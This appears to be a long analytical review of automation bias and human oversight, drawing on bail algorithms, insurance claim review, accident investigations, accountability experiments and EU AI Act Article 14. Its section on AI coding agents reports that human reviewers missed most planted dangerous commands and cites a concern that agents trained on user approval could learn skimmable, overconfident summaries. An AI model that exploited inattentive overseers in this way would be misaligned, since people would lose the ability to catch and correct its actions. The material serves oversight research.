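This may not contradict the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm, because the two studies made different comparisons and covered different tools and judges. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did, which tests only how well it ranks defendants by risk. The Wisconsin analysis evaluated the recommendations as they stood. An algorithm can rank people well and still recommend cash bail too often.

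#### When judges do follow the algorithm

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and concluded that the scores have had modest effects at most, with no evidence of over-reliance. They cite a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which the influence of recommendations declined over time, whereas growing complacency would have increased it.

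Recommendations can have a modest effect on average but a large one in marginal cases. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For instance, if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm recommended release.

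Elections provide similar evidence. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. An election gives a judge no new reason to trust an algorithm, so fear of public criticism explains the change better than automation bias does. Because the judges' formal role stayed the same, the result supports the first half of the claim under test, but it does not support the idea that trust in the machine drives the behaviour.

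### Insurance doctors who rejected claims in bulk

Doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had a formal role much like that of the call screeners but reviewed cases very differently. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, used internal documents and interviews with former executives to show that the doctors rejected claims without opening patients' files. Software flagged claims where the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis, and doctors signed off the rejections in batches. One former company doctor said, "We literally click and submit." Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

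Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the process helped it pay doctors faster for routine procedures and that, because the reviews took place after treatment, nobody was denied care. This answers the charge that Cigna withheld treatment, but not that its doctors approved rejections without reading them. A patient whose claim is rejected may also have to pay the bill.

The doctors signed too quickly to have checked individual cases, but their speed does not show how many rejections were wrong. If the software only matched codes against a sound list, most rejections may have been correct under the policy. The speed also does not show that the doctors trusted the software too much, because their employer let them sign in batches and so had already decided how much review each claim would get.

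In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* by Rucker and Armstrong (2024), Debby Day, another Cigna doctor, said she kept finding errors in files that nurses had prepared, such as the wrong body part or disease. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the file and prevented an almost certain denial. Cigna tracked the minutes its doctors spent on cases, and Day said her managers told her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. Cigna said it does not let its doctors rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation.

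This is one person's account, and the recommendations came from nurses rather than software. It is still a plausible example of how an employer can weaken review without changing anyone's formal duties, by measuring reviewers' speed but not the errors they catch.

### People who supervise AI agents

Claude Code, an AI programming agent made by Anthropic, carries out tasks in many steps and originally asked for the user's permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

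A 97% approval rate, like a high override rate for medical alerts, does not show how many of the decisions were right. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work, so they did not approve everything. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and rejecting a plan for that reason is easier than noticing a dangerous command among dozens of safe ones.

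Anthropic tested whether people reviewing permission requests would notice a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved, and allowed six that the testers refused.

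Testers also did worse as requests accumulated, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with alert fatigue and, unlike most evidence on fatigue, was measured against known correct answers. However, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Mistakes in the test environment also would not damage testers' own projects. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the test when it made the automated checker the default approver for many customers.

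#### Two readings of what experienced users do

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that the design of agents makes careful approval unlikely. Users have to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goal. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than they can read them, and to judge any one step they have to remember what it has already done and what it is working toward. Users cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, have treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assumed that code is correct if it passes its tests.

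The paper adds that poor oversight could feed back into training. If a company treats user approval as a sign of success, it may train agents to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would lead users to check even less. This concern is reasonable, but the paper doesn't measure the effect.

The paper discusses the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. This difference explains why supervising an agent is harder, but it does not show that people could not learn to do it differently.

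Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving each step (being "in the loop") to watching and stepping in when necessary (being "on the loop").

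The rise in interruptions is weak evidence of better oversight. The Decoder, a technology news site, interprets the same figures as showing that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing a request. Without those requests, the person has to interrupt instead, so interruptions would probably rise even if the person paid no more attention. In 32% of cases, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither figure measures how often users stopped something harmful.

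The comparison is also between users with different amounts of experience. People who had a bad result early on may have stopped using the agent, so those with 750 sessions may be a more satisfied and perhaps more skilled group.

Each reading could be right about different users. A researcher could test this by planting harmful actions in sessions that run without approvals and counting how many experienced users interrupt in time. Anthropic's test with hired testers measured only the approval of single commands. It shows that this form of review works badly, but it didn't test whether watching works better.

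### Doctors who stopped using an AI stethoscope

Records of accepted and rejected advice leave out people who have stopped using the tool. The TRICORDER trial shows how much that can matter. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) tested a device that analyses heart sounds for signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation and valve disease, and reported the trial in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope*. It involved 205 UK general practices with more than 1.5 million registered patients, according to Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*.

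The AI-enabled stethoscope worked well but did not significantly increase the overall number of heart failure diagnoses, according to Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries*. Medicine Today's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* gives a likely reason. Use declined during the trial, and many practices used the device infrequently or stopped altogether. Clinicians said it was hard to fit into their workflow.

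Patients whom doctors examined with the device were significantly more likely to be diagnosed with each of the three conditions than matched patients in the comparison group. Some of that difference may be because doctors chose patients they already suspected of having heart disease, since matching can account only for recorded differences. But even a large benefit to those patients would barely raise a practice's total diagnoses if doctors used the device on few patients. For example, doubling detection in one patient in 20 would raise the total by about 5%.

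None of the three tendencies explains this outcome. Doctors who leave a device in a drawer are not accepting its output too readily, and they may have no complaint about its accuracy. The result does support the view that working conditions affect how people use a tool more than its designers' intentions do. A later study of the remaining users would also overestimate how willing doctors in general are to take the device's advice.

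### Decisions with no known right answer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests several warning signs employers could look for in their logs. Reviewers might spend less time on each decision while approving just as many, disagree with the system less over time, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Each sign also has an innocent explanation. A reviewer may have become faster with practice, and a better system gives people less to disagree with. An employer can tell whether a sign points to a problem only if it knows which decisions were correct.

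Records often cannot show whether a decision was right, because the decision determines which outcomes are observed. The county learned whether a family needed services only if a worker screened the report in. Angelova and colleagues had tens of thousands of logged decisions. But when they did not use the random assignment of judges, and allowed for anything from the best to the worst possible behaviour by detained defendants had they been released, their data were compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

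A reviewer may also have aims that the system does not measure. A judge can agree with a score for the risk of reoffending and still not follow it when sentencing, because the judge also considers punishment and deterrence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. It is smaller in bail cases where the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct. A call worker, however, may also have to consider whether the agency has enough staff to investigate.

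Planting a known error avoids these difficulties, but the result applies only to errors of that kind. Anyone who read the commands in Anthropic's test could see that they were dangerous, so people who approved them were probably not reading closely. People who refused them might still have missed a subtler mistake.

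## Accident investigations and workplace case studies

Planted errors can show how often people miss one kind of mistake, but not much about how a missed mistake leads to disaster. Accident investigators work backwards from the disaster, using flight recorders, vehicle logs and interviews to reconstruct what an operator saw and did. In three well-documented accidents, the operators were pilots who had to take over from an autopilot, hospital staff who had to approve a prescription, and a driver who had to monitor an experimental self-driving car.

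### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams took nearly two years to recover the flight recorders, which provide much of the evidence in the BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). (The BEA is France's air accident investigation authority.)

The captain had left the cockpit to rest, leaving two copilots in charge as fallback operators. If the autopilot disconnected, one had to fly by hand while the other monitored the flight path. They then had to identify the fault and carry out the procedure for it.

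The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected. The pilot flying took the controls and pulled the nose up sharply. The other pilot noticed the climb and told him several times to descend, but the pilot flying corrected too little.

Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling up. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea less than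 three minutes later.

The instruments made the problem hard to recognise. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but no message told the pilots that the computers had detected inconsistent speeds. A different alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. Guidance bars on the displays disappeared and came back, sometimes directing the pilots to raise the nose. The stall warning also stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the system then treated its angle readings as invalid. The warning could therefore restart when the pilots lowered the nose and stop when they raised it. At least twice, the pilot flying responded to the renewed warning by pulling up.

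Deskilling is the closest of the three tendencies to what the BEA found, although never-skilling may describe it better, because neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, when they knew the warning was coming. Most of the experienced pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator tests also set off the stall warning when their airspeed readings failed.

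Automation bias may have contributed. The BEA suggested that the pilot flying followed the guidance bars and may have believed, as others did, that this aircraft could not stall. Its software normally prevents a stall, but the aircraft lost that protection when it lost its airspeed readings. Both suggestions are plausible guesses, since the recorders could not capture what he was thinking. Alert fatigue is a poor explanation, because airline pilots hardly ever hear a stall warning. This crew may have distrusted the warning because it had sounded briefly just after the autopilot disconnected.

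Other causes had little to do with automation bias, deskilling or alert fatigue. Air France had begun replacing that model of probe only two days before the accident. The European regulator knew about the icing problem but had decided not to make the replacement mandatory. The captain had left the cockpit without clearly telling the two copilots which of them was in charge, and the autopilot's sudden disconnection startled them.

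The BEA compared the accident with 17 similar events to see whether another crew would have responded in the same way. The crews in those events rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with what was happening. The procedure therefore seems to have had little influence on crews in general. The comparison explains why this crew did not use the procedure better than it explains the crash, because the earlier incidents had not led to a serious departure from the flight path. Investigators could not establish why this pilot kept pulling up.

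### An antibiotic overdose in San Francisco

In July 2013, staff at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) children's hospital gave 16-year-old Pablo Garcia 38½ antibiotic pills instead of one, according to HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015). Garcia, who had a rare genetic disease, was there for a routine colonoscopy. Robert Wachter, a UCSF physician, investigated the error for his book *The Digital Doctor*.

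Three people were "in the loop" because each had to approve the dose. A doctor entered the order, a pharmacist reviewed it, and a nurse checked the medicine before giving it. The book's chapter *The Pharmacist* explains that the hospital let no order go directly from the doctor to the nurse.

Garcia usually took one pill containing 160 mg of one of the antibiotic's two ingredients. Because he weighed less than 40 kg, hospital policy required the doctor to prescribe by weight, which gave a dose of 193 mg. The pharmacist asked her to change this to match the 160 mg pill. She typed "160", but the computer was expecting milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Garcia weighed 38.6 kg, so it calculated a dose of

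160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg, or about 38½ pills.

The doctor and the pharmacist each dismissed an overdose alert. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that the nurse doubted the dose but did not ask the head nurse, who was busy. When she scanned the medicine's barcode, the computer confirmed the number of pills. The patient, Garcia, took them all. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he recovered.

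Nicholas Carr, who writes about automation on the blog Rough Type, sees complacency, automation bias and alert fatigue in this case. Alert fatigue is a likely explanation for the two dismissals. In the chapter *The Doctor*, Wachter describes alerts as a constant nuisance, set off even by giving a feverish child Tylenol every four hours. But two dismissals cannot show that either person had become less responsive over time. The doctor also had a specific reason to discount the alert, because she believed she was entering the dose the pharmacist had just requested.

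The nurse's decision is a clearer example of the strong form of automation bias. She noticed that the dose was odd but accepted it after the computer confirmed it. The scanner checked only that the pills matched the order, so it would have confirmed any dose the doctor entered by mistake.

The hospital's investigation found numerous faults in its systems, according to KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015). Several had nothing to do with how the staff responded to automation. The policy on dosing by weight created the need for a correction, and the order screen made it easy to enter the correction in the wrong unit. The computer also had no hard limit on doses. A robot packed the pills, which removed another chance to notice the error. In *The Robot*, Wachter watches pharmacy technicians gather pills by hand for some orders, and a technician who had to count out 38½ pills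 for one dose might well have questioned it.

Wachter explains the case with the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and harm occurs when the holes line up. In a passage quoted by Longreads, Wachter argues that shrinking the holes or adding overlapping slices usually works better than trying to eliminate human error. This advice depends on the safeguards being independent. Three independent checks that each miss one error in ten together miss only one in 1,000, but if the second and third accept whatever passes the first, they miss one in ten. The barcode scan did not independently check the dose, yet it seems to have overcome the nurse's doubts.

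Similar errors have reached other patients. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety website run by a US government agency, summarises a study of antibiotic prescriptions with overridden alerts. The researchers found that these prescriptions were associated with dosing errors and that many of the overdoses caused symptoms. They then used the data to remove some useless alerts.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental Uber driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes in detail the operator's role and the final seconds before the crash.

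Uber's operator was "on the loop". She had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, take control in an emergency, and note unusual events on a tablet. But she was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
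|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as "other", a vehicle or a bicycle | Looking down for most of this time |
| 1.2 | Recognises an imminent collision and holds back its response for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
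| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel |

The system's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not warn the operator during that second.

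The NTSB concluded that the operator's prolonged distraction was a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, enough to become used to it. But drivers of ordinary cars also look at their phones, so it is impossible to tell from this crash alone how much of her distraction came from trust in the system.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system announced that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Because she complied with that alert, her failure to respond sooner to the crash was an omission error rather than alert fatigue. She relied too much on the absence of alerts as a sign that she didn't need to act.

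Uber's decisions made that error more dangerous. Until late 2017, its test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events. Less than five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one operator, while other companies such as GM's Cruise used two (Fortune, 2019). The remaining operator had more to do and no colleague to notice if she looked at her phone. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage.

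Uber also kept the Volvo's own automatic braking off while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its automatic braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulated sensors worked perfectly, so the results may overstate the benefit, but they suggest that the car could have prevented the crash even with an inattentive operator.

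The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight. Herzberg's decision to cross where she did also contributed, and drugs may have impaired her judgment.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people often blame an accident on the nearest human operator, even when that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator similarly absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the crash of Air France 447, where attention to the pilots' mistakes could obscure how automation helped create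 their situation.

The criminal cases after the Tempe crash fit the first part of her argument. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She was the only person criminally charged over the death.

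It is less clear that the operator had little control. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash. She chose to watch a television show, although Uber's rules prohibited using a phone. But she did not control the absence of a second operator, the disabling of automatic emergency braking or the software's delay in warning her.

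Elish's argument would fit better if the operator had hit Herzberg while looking away to record an event on the tablet, as Uber's instructions sometimes required. In the actual case, the operator deserved some of the blame. The stronger objection to the legal outcome is that only she was held criminally responsible, although investigators had found that her employer created much of the danger.

Elish identifies a real risk, but organisations and investigators can avoid it. The NTSB divided responsibility for Herzberg's death among the operator, Uber, Herzberg herself and the state. The nurse who gave Garcia the pills was the last person who could have prevented the San Francisco overdose, but the hospital looked for faults in its systems and let Wachter publicise the case.

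### An accounting firm without its software

Accidents last minutes, so they cannot show how a skill fades over years. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied this slower process in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, a case study of an accounting firm that had relied for years on software to manage its records of fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. Among other tasks, the software calculated depreciation, which spreads an asset's cost over its useful life. For example, a business might record a $50,000 machine that lasts ten years as an expense of $5,000 a year.

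When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants discovered that they no longer understood work they were still responsible for. The researchers interviewed people at the firm and examined company documents to find out how this had happened, then drew the causes as a set of loops.

When software works well, accountants rely on it more and become complacent. The organisation becomes complacent too, because managers see no reason to pay for practice or training. Accountants then become less attentive to what the software is doing, stop maintaining their own knowledge, and check its results less carefully. Their skills erode, which makes them more dependent on the software. Staff and managers may not notice the loss as long as the software produces acceptable results.

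This suggests how losing skill could make people rely more on automation even if they do not notice the loss, since accountants who cannot judge a result have little choice but to accept it.

The evidence for each causal link is weaker than the evidence for the overall problem. Nobody tested the accountants before the firm adopted the software, so some may never have had the skills. People also explained years of gradual change after its consequences were obvious, and may have made it seem more orderly than it was. The causal loops plausibly explain one firm's experience, but they do not show how common the process is.

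### Hindsight and missing successes

Hindsight affects accounts of accidents even more strongly. In The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), Wachter recalls asking the nurse what she had been thinking when she gave Garcia the pills. She answered, "what a good kid he is to take all of these pills", and began to cry. At the time, the computer had confirmed the dose and the patient had an unusual disease, though the dose seems absurd to anyone who knows about the seizure. Hindsight can exaggerate how obvious an error was, but she did have some sense of this one, because she had doubted the dose beforehand.

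Investigators can reduce this bias by asking what a typical operator would have done. The BEA compared Air France 447 with the 17 similar events. The NTSB did not assume that an attentive operator would have seen Herzberg as soon as the sensors detected her, because drivers on a curve do not usually look far outside their lane. Both methods still depend on judgments about what counts as typical.

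Because accident investigations select cases that ended badly, even a careful reconstruction can show only how causes combined, not how often the same combination is harmless. In Uber's Tempe crash, automatic emergency braking was disabled, which left nothing to compensate for an inattentive operator. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. If operators had watched their phones on 500 of those trips, the rate would be one fatal crash per 500 distracted trips, but it would be one per 25,000 if they had done so on 25,000.

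Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, but supervisors usually checked the footage only after someone reported a possible violation, so nobody knows how many operators actually broke it. The accounting firm case has a similar problem. The researchers chose the firm because its staff had lost skills, and they would have had no such loss to investigate at firms whose staff had kept theirs.

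Successful interventions can also go unrecorded. The NTSB describes an earlier incident in which an oncoming car entered the lane of an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself. The operator took control and steered away, avoiding the oncoming car but hitting a parked one. Overriding the system appears to have been right, although the published account does not establish whether the system would have reacted in time. The incident is on a list of 37 crashes and other incidents only because the test vehicle hit the parked car.

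Other operators probably prevented collisions, but crash records don't include collisions that were avoided. These operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks while the system was driving, which its designers had not allowed for. Uber's tablet let operators mark a takeover as critical, so the company could have counted many of these interventions and checked how often they were necessary.

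## Studies that vary the operator's role

Experimenters can test whether operators would do better in a different role by giving people the same task and system but different responsibilities. Few have done so, and most of those who did used students. Accident reports do not allow this comparison, because each accident happens only once, under one set of rules. Military doctrine, oversight laws and malpractice suits also change what operators must do or answer for, but they usually change other things at the same time.

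### Accountability for accuracy

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, separates responsibility, an obligation set in advance, from accountability, a readiness to explain one's actions to others. A job description can make operators responsible for checking a system without leading them to expect anyone to ask how they checked it.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to account for their performance, either overall or on a specific part of the task. Participants showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable for another part of the task, such as tracking a target. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) contrasts the benefit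 of accountability with evidence that becoming more proficient with AI does not reliably reduce automation bias.

This result suggests that roles matter, because the task and the aid stayed the same. It also suggests that employers can weaken checking by holding people accountable for the wrong thing. Cigna, for example, tracked how many minutes its doctors spent on each case.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat, using an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. Changing the operator's role therefore seems to have cancelled the effect of the aid's reliability. But each combination of aid and accountability had only about 13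 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the two accountable groups.

By contrast, Mosier and colleagues found that imposed accountability made no significant difference to the pilots they tested. Airline pilots know they may have to explain a mistake to their employer or an investigator, so an experimenter's instructions may add little. Students in a laboratory usually have nobody to answer to, so their results may overstate what another accountability rule would achieve in a profession that already has several.

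Wilkins tested whether accountability works without an authority figure in the room. Forty people played a simulation game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the rest were told that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures: the resources they shared, their own scores and their partner's scores. But those who expected an interview did not rate themselves as significantly more prepared to justify their decisions, so accountability may not explain the difference. People who thought nobody was collecting data may instead have taken the game less seriously.

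Wilkins also cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide and do not know the views of the person they will answer to. Many operators do know those views, and a reviewer whose manager wants the queue cleared could satisfy the manager by approving everything. Most of these experiments were short, so it is also unclear how long the effect of accountability lasts.

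### A second person on the same task

Organisations often try to catch more errors by adding a second person. Skitka tested this with the 144 students mentioned earlier, who formed 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. In each pair, both students had to monitor the system. The "pilot" also tracked the target and pressed all the buttons, while the "co-pilot" solved multiplication problems.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in the published version that pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid had not announced and to follow its wrong instructions. On average, crews missed 31% of the unannounced events. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, but the pairs gained no such benefit. The multiplication problems may have distracted the co-pilots, or each student may have relied on the other.

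The same experiment varied the rule about checking. The experimenters told some students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others that they had to. Another group had to check and also learned about automation bias and how to avoid it.

| What students were told | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check | 3.84 |
| They must check | 3.31 |
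| They must check, with an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 |

Replacing "could" with "must" changes almost nothing except the formal role. It did not significantly reduce errors, which supports the claim that roles matter little, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. With about 32 crews in each group, the results are compatible with anything from slightly more errors to about 1.5 fewer out of six. Also, nobody enforced the rule. Explaining the bias to students led them to follow fewer wrong instructions but did not help them notice more of the events that the aid missed. Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions made no difference.

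A second person can make the first less careful. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* compared people who monitored an automated process alone with people who shared the job with someone else. Those who shared it and expected no individual feedback cross-checked the automation less and found 25% fewer of its failures. Their combined performance was no better than that of people working alone. Psychologists call it *social loafing* when people put in less effort in a group than alone.

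When people who shared the job expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the team then did better than an individual. Each person's own performance would now be visible, but the automation was the same and both people were still responsible for monitoring it. This is some of the clearest evidence that the way an organisation assigns responsibility can change behaviour.

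*Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?*, by Pinker, describes a study in which Helene Cymek of the Technical University of Berlin and colleagues asked 44 volunteers to inspect electronic components for defects. Half worked alone, and the others double-checked components that a robot had supposedly already inspected. According to The Psychologist, those who followed the robot inspected the components less attentively, although they believed they had taken responsibility for the task. The researchers suggest that these volunteers looked at the components without fully processing what they saw. If so, asking operators whether they take their role seriously will not show whether they are doing it well.

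Social loafing does not always occur when people check the same work one after another. In an experiment on inspecting materials for flaws, people who expected someone else to repeat their inspection put in as much effort as people who worked alone.

Hospitals rely heavily on double checks, but a 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that having two people check a medicine leads to fewer errors or less harm than having one. *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024), by the consultancy Human Reliability, cites this review and distinguishes independent checks from "primed" checks, in which the first person shares information that could bias the second. If a nurse asks a colleague to confirm that a dose is 5 ml, the colleague already has an answer in mind, so a rule requiring two signatures may add little to a single check.

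### The Patriot and AEGIS air-defence systems

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS both use radar to track aircraft and missiles, and guide missiles to shoot them down. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses them to show how organisations can influence automation bias. Operators of either system can be in the loop, where they identify targets themselves or let the system identify threats but decide when to fire. They can also be on the loop, where the system fires automatically unless they stop it.

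Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system, partly because operators have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said Army training emphasised rote drills over judgment. Patriot's reputation for success in the 1991 Gulf War gave operators another reason to trust it.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft that had been wrongly identified as threats, killing three people. In a third friendly-fire incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator who could have prevented the attack on a wrongly identified target approved it.

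A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, attributed the incidents to a chain of human and machine failures. It criticised Patriot's displays and software as well as the way the Army used the system, so the operators' trust in Patriot was only part of the explanation.

The Navy gave people more of the work. Several qualified sailors help to identify a radar contact, even when AEGIS is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might malfunction, but it also told sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct response. Relying more on people did not necessarily make the Navy slower to fire.

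In 1988, the AEGIS-equipped USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had received warnings of an attack. The crew relied too little on correct information from the machine, which is the opposite of automation bias.

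Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisational policy significantly affects automation bias, but that no policy eliminates the risk. Their comparison makes this plausible but does not measure how much policy matters. The accidents happened 15 years apart, against different threats, and the comparison does not include how often each system's operators prevented a mistaken attack. The Navy manual dates from three years after the *Vincennes* accident, so it cannot show what that crew had learned, and the Navy may have added its warnings in response to the accident.

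### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products and many systems used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission estimated that they make up 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market.

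The provider must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" that they may rely on the system too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

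Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Research on double checks suggests that keeping the confirmations separate matters a great deal, because the check is no longer independent if the second person sees that the first has already confirmed the match.

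The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for systems used in sensitive areas such as education and asylum, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Whether a particular system must already comply depends on its category and on what became of that proposal.

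In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. The legislative history does not explain why. Overseers could also be too sceptical of a system, or accept its advice only when it confirms their own views, as some of the police officers and judges in earlier studies did.

Their main objection is that the Act gives the duty to enable awareness of automation bias to the provider, who is the wrong party or at least only one of the right ones. The bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, where the provider may have no control over the number of cases or the time allowed for each. A provider could include a clear warning about over-reliance, and a deployer could still give each reviewer 300 cases a day. Article 26 limits this problem by requiring the deployer to supply training, authority and support, but it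 does not specifically require them to address automation bias.

The duty is also hard to enforce. To prove that an overseer relied too much on a system, a regulator may need to know what the correct decision was, and many high-risk decisions have no agreed answer. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards used to implement the Act refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable. They also ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of requiring only awareness of it.

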